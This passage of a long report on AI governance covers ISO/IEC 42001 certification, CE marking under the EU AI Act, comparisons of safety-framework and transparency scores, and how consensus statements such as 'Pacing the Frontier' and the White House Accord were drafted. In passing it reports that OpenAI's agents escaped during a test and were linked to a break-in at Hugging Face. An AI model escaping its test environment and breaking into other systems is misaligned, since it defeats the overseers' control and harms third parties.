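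The certificate still has some value, because poor management causes accidents. Management-system auditors look for gaps in how staff escalate problems, and they might have found the gap at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in.

### CE marking under the EU AI Act

A manufacturer uses a CE mark to declare that its product meets EU law. The EU AI Act of 2024 extends the mark to high-risk AI systems. AI is high-risk if it is part of a product that must already be checked by outside assessors under EU safety law, such as many medical devices, or if it serves one of the purposes in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants, grading students or identifying people by their faces. A general-purpose chatbot usually meets neither condition, so it has no CE mark under the Act. The lack of a mark is not evidence that the chatbot is unsafe.

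Article 43 determines who carries out the assessment:

- **Most Annex III uses, including hiring, education and credit scoring:** The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, assesses itself without a notified body.
- **Biometric systems, such as face recognition:** The provider may assess itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, which are European standards that the European Commission has formally recognised, or substitute specifications from the Commission. Otherwise it must use a notified body.
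- **AI in products such as medical devices:** The provider follows the procedure that already applies to the product, which often requires a notified body.

In a self-assessment, the provider checks its own quality management, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that it designed and monitors the system as the documentation describes. A notified body can inspect the training and test data, demand further tests or run its own. If it still can't tell whether the system meets the requirements, it can obtain access to the trained model. No other scheme in the table allows an outside check this deep, but the Act requires it for relatively few systems. It may become even rarer in biometrics, because once suitable standards exist, providers that follow them can avoid the notified body.

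The Act's recitals, which give the reasons for its rules, justify self-assessment as an initial arrangement on the grounds that existing certifiers' experience is in product safety. This is a reasonable argument for a transitional rule, but a less convincing one for a permanent rule covering systems that decide who gets a job or a loan.

The provider always signs the declaration of conformity and takes legal responsibility for it. If a notified body took part, its identification number appears beside the CE mark, so a buyer can tell whether an outsider was involved.

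Providers do not have to meet these requirements yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law of 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission had proposed a delay partly because the harmonised standards were late. Until the duties apply, a CE mark on a device that contains AI will generally show that the device meets other EU laws, such as those on medical devices or radio equipment.

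### Who can challenge a result

Under ISO's rules, an organisation can appeal to a certifier to reconsider a decision about it, such as the withdrawal of its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Customers, rivals and members of the public can only file complaints.

Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certifier that receives a complaint about a certified company must consider whether the company's management system is working. Someone not previously involved in the matter must make or review the decision, and the certifier must tell the complainant when the complaint process ends. A dissatisfied complainant can then complain to the accreditation body, which can suspend the certifier's accreditation. But the certifier, the company and the complainant decide together how much to make public, so other customers may never hear about a justified complaint.

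Complainants also need evidence that a chatbot maker's management system has failed. A record of ignored reports might prove this, but one dangerous answer from the chatbot doesn't.

Article 44 of the EU's AI Act requires an appeal procedure against the decisions of notified bodies, including decisions to issue certificates. A provider can clearly appeal if a notified body refuses or withdraws its certificate, but it is uncertain who else can. The final article does not define who may appeal, although the Commission's 2021 draft would have allowed appeals by parties with a "legitimate interest" in the decision. A person whom a face-recognition system has misidentified might therefore have to argue that they are entitled to appeal before anyone considers the certificate. If a provider has assessed its own system, there is no notified body's decision to appeal against.

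Article 85 is much more open, because it lets any person or organisation with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, even if they have suffered no harm. The authority can investigate, order corrections and have a system taken off the market. However, Article 85 only requires the authority to take complaints into account and handle them under its own procedures. By contrast, EU data protection law entitles complainants to learn the outcome and to go to court if the regulator does not deal with their complaint.

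### A homework chatbot with a card and a certificate

Suppose a small company in Singapore sells a homework chatbot built on another developer's model. The company states on the chatbot's info card that it filters out self-harm content and has tested the filters. It also holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an accredited certifier. A parent wants to know whether the chatbot is safe for a 13-year-old.

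The parent can infer that the company has considered self-harm content, has publicly committed to filtering it and offers some way to report problems. The parent can also infer from the certificate that auditors examined how the company manages AI, probably within the past year, and that the company corrected any serious failures they found. Together, these facts make a report of a harmful answer more likely to reach someone whose job is to deal with it.

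The parent cannot infer that the filters work. The company wrote the card itself, and the auditors may have seen records of the filter tests without checking the results. The certificate might not cover the chatbot if the company chose a narrower scope. It also provides no information about the developer of the underlying model.

A published report on self-harm content from an accredited tester would be better evidence, though only about the version tested. If the company switched to a cheaper model a month later, the report would be out of date. The certificate would remain valid, and the card would change only if the company considered the switch significant.

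If the filters fail and the child sees self-harm content, the parent can report this to the company. If the company ignores the report and leaves the card unchanged, the parent can complain to the certifier. ISO/IEC 42001 includes controls on informing users and on letting outsiders report harm, and a company must justify omitting any of them. The complaint would therefore concern the management system itself, and the certifier would have to deal with it. The certificate thus indirectly gives the card some of the force that IMDA's voluntary guidelines lack.

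If the company sold the chatbot to European schools for grading pupils, the chatbot would be a high-risk system from December 2027 and need a CE mark, although the company could still do the assessment itself. A parent could then complain to an authority that can remove the chatbot from the market, which neither the certifier nor the accreditation body can do.

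## What counts and scores of published safety documents show

One developer's safety document doesn't show whether its gaps are normal for the industry. Researchers can find out by checking many such documents against the same list, and model cards suit this because their format is fairly standard. Margaret Mitchell, then at Google, and her co-authors proposed model cards in 2019, partly to show how well a model performs for different groups of people. Hugging Face later adopted the format for models uploaded to its site, and Liang and colleagues analysed 32,000 of these cards.

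*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) sorted the contents of 100 Hugging Face cards into 11 categories and separately coded passages that gave specific details or metrics. The cards often mentioned safety tests, bias and limitations, but rarely in any depth. Over 80% contained nothing on interpretability, which concerns how a model arrives at its outputs. *AdaQE-CG* (2026), a paper on generating cards automatically, reports that safety considerations added almost nothing to the cards' completeness. Cards for language models were the least complete and made up 88% of the model cards in the dataset.

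Many people who upload models to Hugging Face are hobbyists or work in small teams, so these results are weak evidence about OpenAI or Google, which publish much longer documents. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) criticises published system cards for leaving out incidents that the developer has fixed, and for ignoring the parts of a system around the model, such as login controls and activity logs. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra is a partial exception, since it covers a simulation based on the Hugging Face break-in.

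Nobody seems to have counted how often system cards name outside testers, report disagreements among them or identify who approved the text. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) uses a review of 52 papers to propose a standard way to report AI tests, which would make such a count easier.

### Three ways to score a developer

Three larger projects score the developers themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines what companies promise in their safety frameworks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures how much companies disclose about their main models. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asks a panel to grade companies' safety practices for its AI Safety Index.

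| | Framework evaluation | Transparency Index | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 12 safety frameworks | 13 companies | 9 companies, with evidence up to 3 June 2026 |
| Coding scheme | 65 weighted criteria, each scored from 0% to 100% | 100 indicators | 37 indicators in six areas, without fixed weights |
| Scorers | Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit | Researchers, mostly at US universities | Seven experts chosen by the institute |
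| Companies' chance to respond | None described | Could submit a report and clarify it | Could answer a survey before grading |
| Main result | Median of 18% | Average of 40.69 out of 100 | Best grade C+ |

### What the safety frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational, so a low score doesn't show that a company is careless by the standards of a young industry. But they also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best existing promise on every criterion, so most companies could promise much more without inventing anything.

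The sample excludes companies with no framework. Six of these, including Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), pledged at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024 to publish one but had not done so. Counting each of them as 0% would lower the median from 18% to 13.5%.

One researcher scored three of the four areas, a second scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency. The team published a quotation and its reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so companies and readers can see the basis for any score and dispute it, which is harder to do with most of the companies' own safety claims.

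The totals are harder to interpret, because they depend on several layers of weights. Take the criterion that a company should promise to let external evaluators write their reports independently. All twelve companies scored 0% on it. For Anthropic, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The promise makes up 15% of the score for openness about test results. The other 85% is for sharing the results, where Anthropic scored 90%. Its score for openness is therefore 0.85 × 90 + 0.15 × 0 = 76.5%.
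2. Openness makes up 10% of the score for monitoring. With its results on the other parts, Anthropic scored 51% for monitoring.
3. Monitoring is half of the score for risk treatment. Anthropic scored 32% on the other half, which covers its safeguards, and about 41% for risk treatment as a whole.
4. Risk treatment counts for a quarter of the total, as do risk identification (26%), risk analysis (21%) and governance (49%). The average is 34%.

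If Anthropic had made the promise in full, its score for openness would have risen by 15 points but its total by only 0.19 points, and the published total would still have been 34%. A board committee that oversees all decisions about risk can raise the total by up to 2.5 points, about 13 times as much. A reader deciding whether to trust published external tests might reasonably reverse those weights, and would find the individual scores more useful than the ranking.

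The scores also predate the revisions of 2026. Stelling and colleagues read version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which still contained the pledge to pause.

xAI and Google DeepMind changed their frameworks during the study, which allowed a comparison of the old and new versions. In February 2025, xAI committed to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but in August it wrote that it "may notify" them. Google DeepMind replaced the three internal councils named in its framework with an "appropriate governance function". It also removed a specific threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. Neither company clearly justified the changes. They may have had good reasons, but outsiders can't tell whether an unexplained change corrects a mistake or weakens a commitment. Anthropic did publish extensive reasons for dropping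 its pledge, so critics could at least respond to them.

### What companies disclose

The average score in the Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Changes in method partly explain both the rise and the fall. In 2024 the project team began asking companies to submit reports, and companies used them to release previously unpublished information. For 2025 Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the indicators and added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so the 2024 and 2025 averages don't measure quite the same thing.

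Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers in both years, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Among the companies the team scored in both years, Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14. Anthropic lost only 5, which could easily be due to the new indicators.

IBM scored 95, the highest score in the project's history, and xAI and Midjourney shared last place with 14. IBM's score does not show that its models are the safest, because only five of the 100 indicators are directly about assessing risks. Twelve concern where training data came from, and nine concern computing resources, including water use. Two of the five risk indicators cover whether the developer names the outsiders who tested the model before release and those it contracted to assess its risks, but not what those outsiders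 concluded or whether they disagreed.

Scores also depend on how much effort companies put into taking part. Seven of the 13 companies wrote their own reports. The team compiled information on the other six, including Anthropic, with some help from AI agents whose findings it checked by hand. Companies that wrote reports and discussed them at length with the team scored considerably higher. That is fair if the aim is to reward openness, but a low score could reflect either secrecy or a lack of interest in the index.

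### What expert reviewers conclude

The Future of Life Institute considers news reports, safety benchmark results and a 35-question survey as well as documents. Five of the nine companies answered the survey in 2026: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. Reviewers graded companies from A to F in the areas they knew best and decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged their grades for each area and then averaged the areas. It keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see whether a C came from general agreement or from a split between a B and a D.

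Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. All of them scored lowest on existential safety, which covers plans for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. No company got more than a D+ in that category, and six got an F. The reviewers also criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or withdrawing pledges to pause. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the findings suggest the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a lasting replacement.

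Meta nevertheless moved up from sixth place to fourth, and the institute credits it with a more detailed framework. This may well be an improvement, because it is easier to hold a company to a detailed framework. But the reviewers also say that Meta's commitment to pausing weakened while its documents improved.

### Why the rankings disagree

Five companies appear in all three projects. The Transparency Index sorts companies into top, middle and bottom groups, and the middle group averages 36.

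| Company | Framework evaluation | Transparency Index | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34%, 1st of 12 | Middle | C+, 1st of 9 |
| OpenAI | 33%, 2nd | Middle | C, 2nd |
| Google DeepMind (Google in the Transparency Index) | 20%, 5th | Middle | C, 3rd |
| Meta | 21%, 4th | Middle | D+, 4th |
| xAI | 16%, joint 8th | Bottom | F, 7th |

Meta is one point ahead of Google DeepMind in the framework evaluation but well behind it in the AI Safety Index. Stelling and colleagues say they scored only explicit commitments. Meta describes how its models could contribute to catastrophes and how it will monitor them after release, while Google DeepMind often writes that it "may" do something. The AI Safety Index also counts research and testing, on which Google DeepMind does better. A company could therefore raise its framework score by promising more, but additional research and testing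 would count only in the Index.

The one-point lead also depends on how the areas are weighted. If risk treatment counted twice as much as each of the other three areas, Google DeepMind would overtake Meta, 21.8% to 21%. If governance were left out, OpenAI would score higher than Anthropic. Differences this small shouldn't influence anyone's view of which company is safer.

DeepSeek is a more extreme case. It is in the middle group of the Transparency Index, above xAI and Mistral, but failed the AI Safety Index. This is probably because DeepSeek releases its models openly, which involves disclosing technical information, but has no safety framework and says little about how it would handle extreme risks. Both results can be correct, since a company can be open about a model without having done much to make it safe.

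### Late and missing model cards

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. The company told TechCrunch that it considered the first release experimental, although the public could already use the model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model was not a frontier model (one of the most advanced), and so would not get a separate card.

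Both explanations rely on categories that the company defines. A release can be experimental for the developer and still expose users to the same risks as any other. OpenAI's argument is better, because a model weaker than existing ones is less likely to create new dangers. But readers needed test results to confirm that GPT-4.1 was weaker.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, despite having committed to sharing evaluation results, as Stelling and colleagues point out. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. It published a card on 20 August, about six weeks after the release. The same month, xAI issued a final version of its framework without the specific capability thresholds in its earlier draft. Grok 4's results on hacking tests exceeded the draft's thresholds.

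Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 75% for its commitment to tell the public about the risks of its models. Google DeepMind, which publishes model cards but doesn't commit to them in its framework, got 25% on the same criterion. The scores correctly rate the companies' promises under the evaluation's rules, but a reader could easily take them as a description of how the companies behave.

### Whether a better score means a safer company

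A company can raise its score by disclosing more without changing anything else. In 2024, some companies gained points in the Transparency Index by clarifying that they didn't use human labour to create training data. This was useful to know, but the companies had already been working that way.

None of the three projects can verify what companies report about themselves. The Future of Life Institute has to assume that official statements are true, and calls this a significant limitation. Stelling and colleagues can award points for a promise to hire auditors even if the company then picks incompetent ones. They warn that they may underrate companies that are careful but write little, and overrate those that write detailed commitments but don't keep them.

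The Hugging Face break-in is a rough test of how much the scores can predict. The AI Safety Index edition published in July 2026, the same month as the break-in, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broad set of tests and its work with external testers. OpenAI's agents escaped during one of its own tests. However, the institute had also recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before using models widely inside the company, and Stelling and colleagues had given it only 25% for incident escalation procedures and 0% for internal audit. Staff failed to escalate early warnings in June, so these criticisms were more informative than the high rank. This is only one case, but it suggests that buyers and regulators should look beyond total scores to the specific criticisms.

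The scorers also have interests and opinions. SaferAI helped G42, an Emirati company, write its framework and then ranked the company third, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, and G42 may deserve its place, since it was the only company with a formal risk committee of managers. But a scorer that had not helped write the framework would have been more credible. Kevin Klyman, a lead contributor to the Transparency Index, took a job at Google in October 2025. The team had finalised the scores by then, and a colleague reviewed his work.

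The institute's own views affect its index more directly. One indicator asks whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. A company that opposes such a ban can lose marks for its opinion. Another indicator asks whether the company answered the institute's survey. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, presented companies' participation as a gain in transparency. That is reasonable, but refusing to fill in one nonprofit's questionnaire is poor evidence of danger. Several reviewers also campaign on AI risk or regulation, which is partly why they know the subject well, and readers who share their concerns will trust the grades more than those who don't.

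The rankings aren't fully independent of each other either. The institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence to assess safety frameworks, though the institute's own reviewers did the grading. If SaferAI overlooked an important feature of a framework, those reviewers might miss it too.

Developers can argue convincingly that it is too dangerous to publish instructions that would help someone build a weapon, or the exact measures that protect a model from theft. The institute couldn't assess spending on protection against theft because companies rarely disclose it. A scoring system can also reward risky disclosures. xAI earned credit for describing five steps in which AI could help design a biological or chemical weapon, and a more detailed description might have scored higher while giving attackers more help.

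But the objection covers only a small part of what is missing. Stelling and colleagues let companies redact dangerous information from their published risk scenarios, and Microsoft scored 75% for external risk reporting although it reserves the right to limit hazardous details. Much of what the Transparency Index lists as missing, such as the sources of training data, is more likely to be commercially sensitive or legally awkward than dangerous. Any of the twelve companies could have promised not to interfere with external evaluators' conclusions and still asked them to leave out hazardous details.

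## Who takes part in consensus statements and standards

Developers write their own safety frameworks and model cards, so readers know whose opinion they are getting. But a few people can write a consensus statement that a thousand sign. To judge how much agreement it represents, readers need to know who could take part, who wrote the text, what happened to objections, and what happens when someone refuses to sign.

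The table compares five recent cases. JTC 21 is the committee that writes the European standards for AI.

| | International AI Safety Report 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier" | White House Accord | EU Code of Practice | JTC 21 standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could take part | Writers picked by the chair; advisers nominated by governments | Employees of leading AI companies | Technology executives at a White House lunch | Nearly 1,000 registered participants | Experts sent by national standards bodies |
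| Who held the pen | The chair and his writers | The organisers, with help from OpenAI | Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly with help from Nvidia's chief executive and officials | 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs | Working groups of experts |
| Where disagreement shows | In the text; advisers can also ask for a footnote or appendix | In signers' optional comments | Nowhere in the text | In changes between public drafts | In national comments and votes |
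| What a refusal does | A government withholds its backing, and the report still appears | Nothing, since silence could mean anything | The company stays outside the pledge | The company must show in another way that it obeys the law | A country is outvoted if enough others agree |

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work. It grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award. Over 100 experts contributed to the second edition, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026). An Expert Advisory Panel with one member each from 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU commented on that edition.

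The drafting rules are public. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set them out for the first edition:

1. The chair decides the scope and appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers.
2. The writers draft the text, and the panel comments on it in at least two meetings.
3. The chair and the secretariat try to bring the panel to a consensus.
4. If they fail, the chair decides.
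5. Panel members see a near-final version. Those who still disagree can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

The rules were due for review before later editions, but in July 2025 the UK government still described the option of noting dissent.

This process gives Bengio much more power than the chair of a climate assessment has. Governments approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) line by line and by consensus, so one country can insist on weaker wording, but no country can easily disown the result. Under Bengio's rules, governments cannot weaken the wording and do not have to endorse it. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a proposal for a separate UN panel, suggests a compromise in which an advisory council could change the wording by a two-thirds vote and the report would include notes of dissent.

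It is therefore wrong to cite the report as the shared view of 29 governments. Bengio (2026) lists the panel among the contributors but adds that it "provided technical feedback only". According to the disclaimer in an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual writer, or the governments that supported it.

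Governments can still give or withhold political backing. When the first edition came out in January 2025, the UK government said that more than 30 countries had mandated it, including France, China and the United States. The American on the UK government's list of panel members that July was a lawyer at the Department of Commerce. By the second edition, the number of nations had fallen from 30 to 29. China stayed, but Bengio confirmed to TIME magazine that the United States had declined to back the report. The American refusal did not delay the report or require any change to it, which is a clear advantage of leaving the final decision to the chair.

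The main weakness is that so much depends on one person's judgement. Bengio warns publicly that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and he chooses the people who decide which disagreements among researchers to mention. The rules do require a range of views, openness about contributors' interests and a clear account of where experts disagree. A report that follows them is more useful than a consensus statement because readers can see which claims are in dispute. But a sceptic who thinks the writers have left out an important objection has no formal way to have it included unless a panel member takes it up.

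Most members on the 2025 list were officials, academics or heads of research institutes. Industry had only a few seats, including one for a Sony executive whom Japan nominated. The UK has more influence than other countries because it commissioned the International AI Safety Report and its AI Security Institute houses the secretariat, according to the Office of the Chair's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. The institute also tests AI models, so the secretariat works for an organisation whose research the report may have to assess.

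### From the extinction statement to "Pacing the Frontier"

People asked to sign an open letter usually see only the finished text and can either sign or decline. The organisers therefore have to guess in advance what people will accept.

Two letters from 2023 show how much wording affects who signs. In March, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In May, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that leading researchers signed the pause letter, but Elon Musk was the only head of an AI company who did. The May statement named a much worse danger but asked for no restrictions, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind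 and Anthropic all signed it.

The organisers of the May statement also limited it to signatories they considered prominent enough, because they thought this would give it more authority. The list of signatories was good evidence that some eminent people took the risk of extinction seriously, which surprised many readers at the time, but it could not show how common that view was. The sentence they signed gave no probability, so someone who put the risk at 1% could sign it alongside someone who put it at 50%.

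"Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, is a letter from employees of the leading AI companies. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter begins by claiming that these companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and warns that AI might then advance faster than people can understand or control it. The signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" that progress, but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet.

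The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the language. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

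The letter criticises no company and makes its only request of the government, so readers who saw it as a staff revolt against employers were mistaken. The signers may still have been sincere, and a letter that companies can accept may achieve more than one they oppose. But it would be a mistake to treat the employees' signatures and the companies' endorsements as independent.

The signers' own comments show how little they had to agree on:

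- Leo Gao of OpenAI thinks that companies and countries must coordinate to slow down in order to survive.
- Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.
- John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, would like the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in.
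- Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doesn't know what form the tools should take and hopes they won't be excessive.

If a senator cited the letter to argue for a mandatory slowdown, Gao would support that but Schulman probably would not. Few signers explained their views, and only 70 of 1,134 had left a public comment in a copy of the list that a GitHub user saved on the day of publication (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*).

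Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, thinks the letter's wording is evasive. It mentions "emerging risks", which the public may take to mean hacking incidents like the one at Hugging Face, while some signers mean human extinction. Mowshowitz agrees that the phrase is deliberately ambiguous but defends it as necessary to get so many signatures. He may be right about the tactics, but someone who wants to know what AI researchers fear would learn more from a precise letter with 100 signatures than from an ambiguous one with 1,000.

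### What share of AI company staff signed

People kept signing the letter after it was published. By the time Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, posted about it, 1,386 people had signed, including her. Mowshowitz quotes her guess that the signers were about 8–10% of all employees at frontier labs, which implies a total workforce of roughly 13,900 to 17,300.

Another estimate gives a much lower share. Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz also quotes, used LinkedIn to count the employees of three companies on the day the letter came out.

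| Company | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

Trask counts far more employees at these three companies alone than Wang's guess implies for the whole industry. Even all 1,386 signatures, some of which came from Meta and elsewhere, would equal only 5.3% of Trask's total. Wang may have meant a narrower group, such as technical staff, but she would then also have to exclude some signers, because the list includes a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer. LinkedIn is also an unreliable record of staff, since people can be slow to update their profiles.

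By Wang's figures, between about 12,500 and 15,900 employees had not signed. Some presumably disagreed with the letter. Others may never have seen it, may have agreed but disliked petitions, or may have worried about their careers. Fear of exposure might explain some of the missing signatures, since even anonymous signers had to trust the organisers not to reveal their names. It can't explain all of them, because employees could sign anonymously, as 267 of the first 1,134 signers did.

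The list therefore sets only a lower limit on support. If Wang is right about the size of the workforce, at least 8–10% of employees were willing to support the text, and the share who agree with it could be anywhere from there to nearly everyone. Reporting that only 8% of AI workers are worried would be as misleading as reporting that AI workers want a slowdown.

Comparisons between companies have the same problem. Anthropic's share is about five times Google's. Anthropic's staff may be more worried, or they may have found it easier to sign because their chief executive had signed. A short anonymous survey would measure staff opinion better than another thousand signatures would. If 400 randomly chosen employees answered, the result would usually be within about five percentage points of the true figure.

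### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pledge on safety controls. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation involving Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, at a state dinner the week before. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg then drafted the text and circulated it before the lunch at which the companies agreed to it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gathered support, and he and government officials reportedly helped shape the wording.

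The sources for this account are anonymous, though the news organisations Semafor and Politico gathered it from several people. If it is correct, the head of a company covered by the pledge wrote it, and his competitors had at most a few days to suggest changes.

Each company promises four layers of control:

1. It monitors its models for dangerous abilities, for instance in hacking or chemical weapons, and ensures that they don't break into other systems.
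2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The Accord is voluntary, and Stan notes that it sets no penalties or timeline. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the Accord "morally binding".

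The Accord's text doesn't specify who chooses the outside auditor, which in practice leaves the choice to each company. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, adds that the text doesn't define who is qualified to assess a company or what independence requires. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), she warns that two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. Her firm sells such assessments and would benefit from strict qualifications, but anyone can confirm the omissions by reading the text. Even ISO/IEC 42001 has accreditation bodies that check the certifiers, whereas the Accord's signatories will set standards in meetings among themselves.

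Because the text was short, people with opposing aims could also cite it in support of their views. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wants the industry to slow down, told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The text supports Amodei's view slightly better because it mentions that its steps might later become law.

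Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and the chief executives of Microsoft and AMD attended the lunch but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. They may have objected to the text, wanted more time or thought it didn't apply to them. A refusal is much more informative when the company explains it. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, notes that Anthropic did not sign another letter that summer, which praised the tradition of openly sharing technology, but published its own position on open models three days later. Outsiders could then compare the two texts.

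### The EU's code and its standards committee

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, finished in July 2025, describes how developers can show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. The European Commission appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs to write it. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations, including developers, academics, rights holders and civil society groups, registered to take part and could comment on three public drafts over about five months.

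Not everyone who registered had the same access. The chairs held separate workshops with the companies that develop the models. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, complained that this gave the companies a privileged role. The chairs had good reason to consult developers, who know which tests are feasible and what they cost. But developers also have an incentive to exaggerate the cost, and critics can't challenge claims made in workshops they don't attend.

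Companies with access did not necessarily get what they wanted. Meta refused to sign the finished code, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. Because the code has separate chapters and the Commission publishes the signatories, outsiders can see fairly precisely what each company rejected, a level of detail the White House Accord doesn't provide.

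Bengio was one of the code's chairs, in the group on technical measures against severe risks, while chairing the International AI Safety Report. He was an obvious choice for both roles, but agreement between the two texts is weaker evidence than it would be if the groups behind them had no members in common.

JTC 21, which writes the AI Act's harmonised standards, belongs to CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations. National standards bodies send experts to the committee and vote on its drafts. Most experts need an employer who will pay for their time, often for years, which favours large companies.

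In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members of JTC 21 and concluded that industry was writing its own rules. Companies and consultancies supplied 55% of the members and civil society 9%, with academics among the remaining 36%. These figures support a milder version of the charge. Industry's share of the members isn't necessarily its share of the influence, because national bodies cast the votes and a consultant may have clients on either side of an argument. But the people who spend months on the wording decide what the national bodies vote on. The trade unions and consumer groups that take part at European level can comment but can't vote.

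Standards need industry experts, because a requirement that nobody can implement or test is useless. It is debatable whether engineers should also settle matters of value, such as how many qualified applicants a hiring system may wrongly reject. A more balanced committee would probably take longer, and JTC 21 was already late. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to let a small group of JTC 21's experts finish the most delayed drafts, so fewer people took part.

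### What surveys show about the spread of opinion

Surveys can measure disagreement that a consensus statement leaves out, because a statement records only what all its signers could accept. In late 2023, a few months after the extinction statement, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The median respondent put the chance that AI would lead to human extinction, or to a similarly severe and permanent loss of control, at 5%. Depending on how the question was worded, 38% to 51% of respondents put it at 10% or more.

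About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Yet almost half of these optimists saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Many of them could have sincerely signed the 2023 statement, and readers would probably have assumed they were pessimists.

Surveys can also be unrepresentative. Only about 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part, and worried people may have been more willing to answer. But AI Impacts chose whom to contact by where they had published, and it recorded the answers of people who would never sign a letter about extinction.

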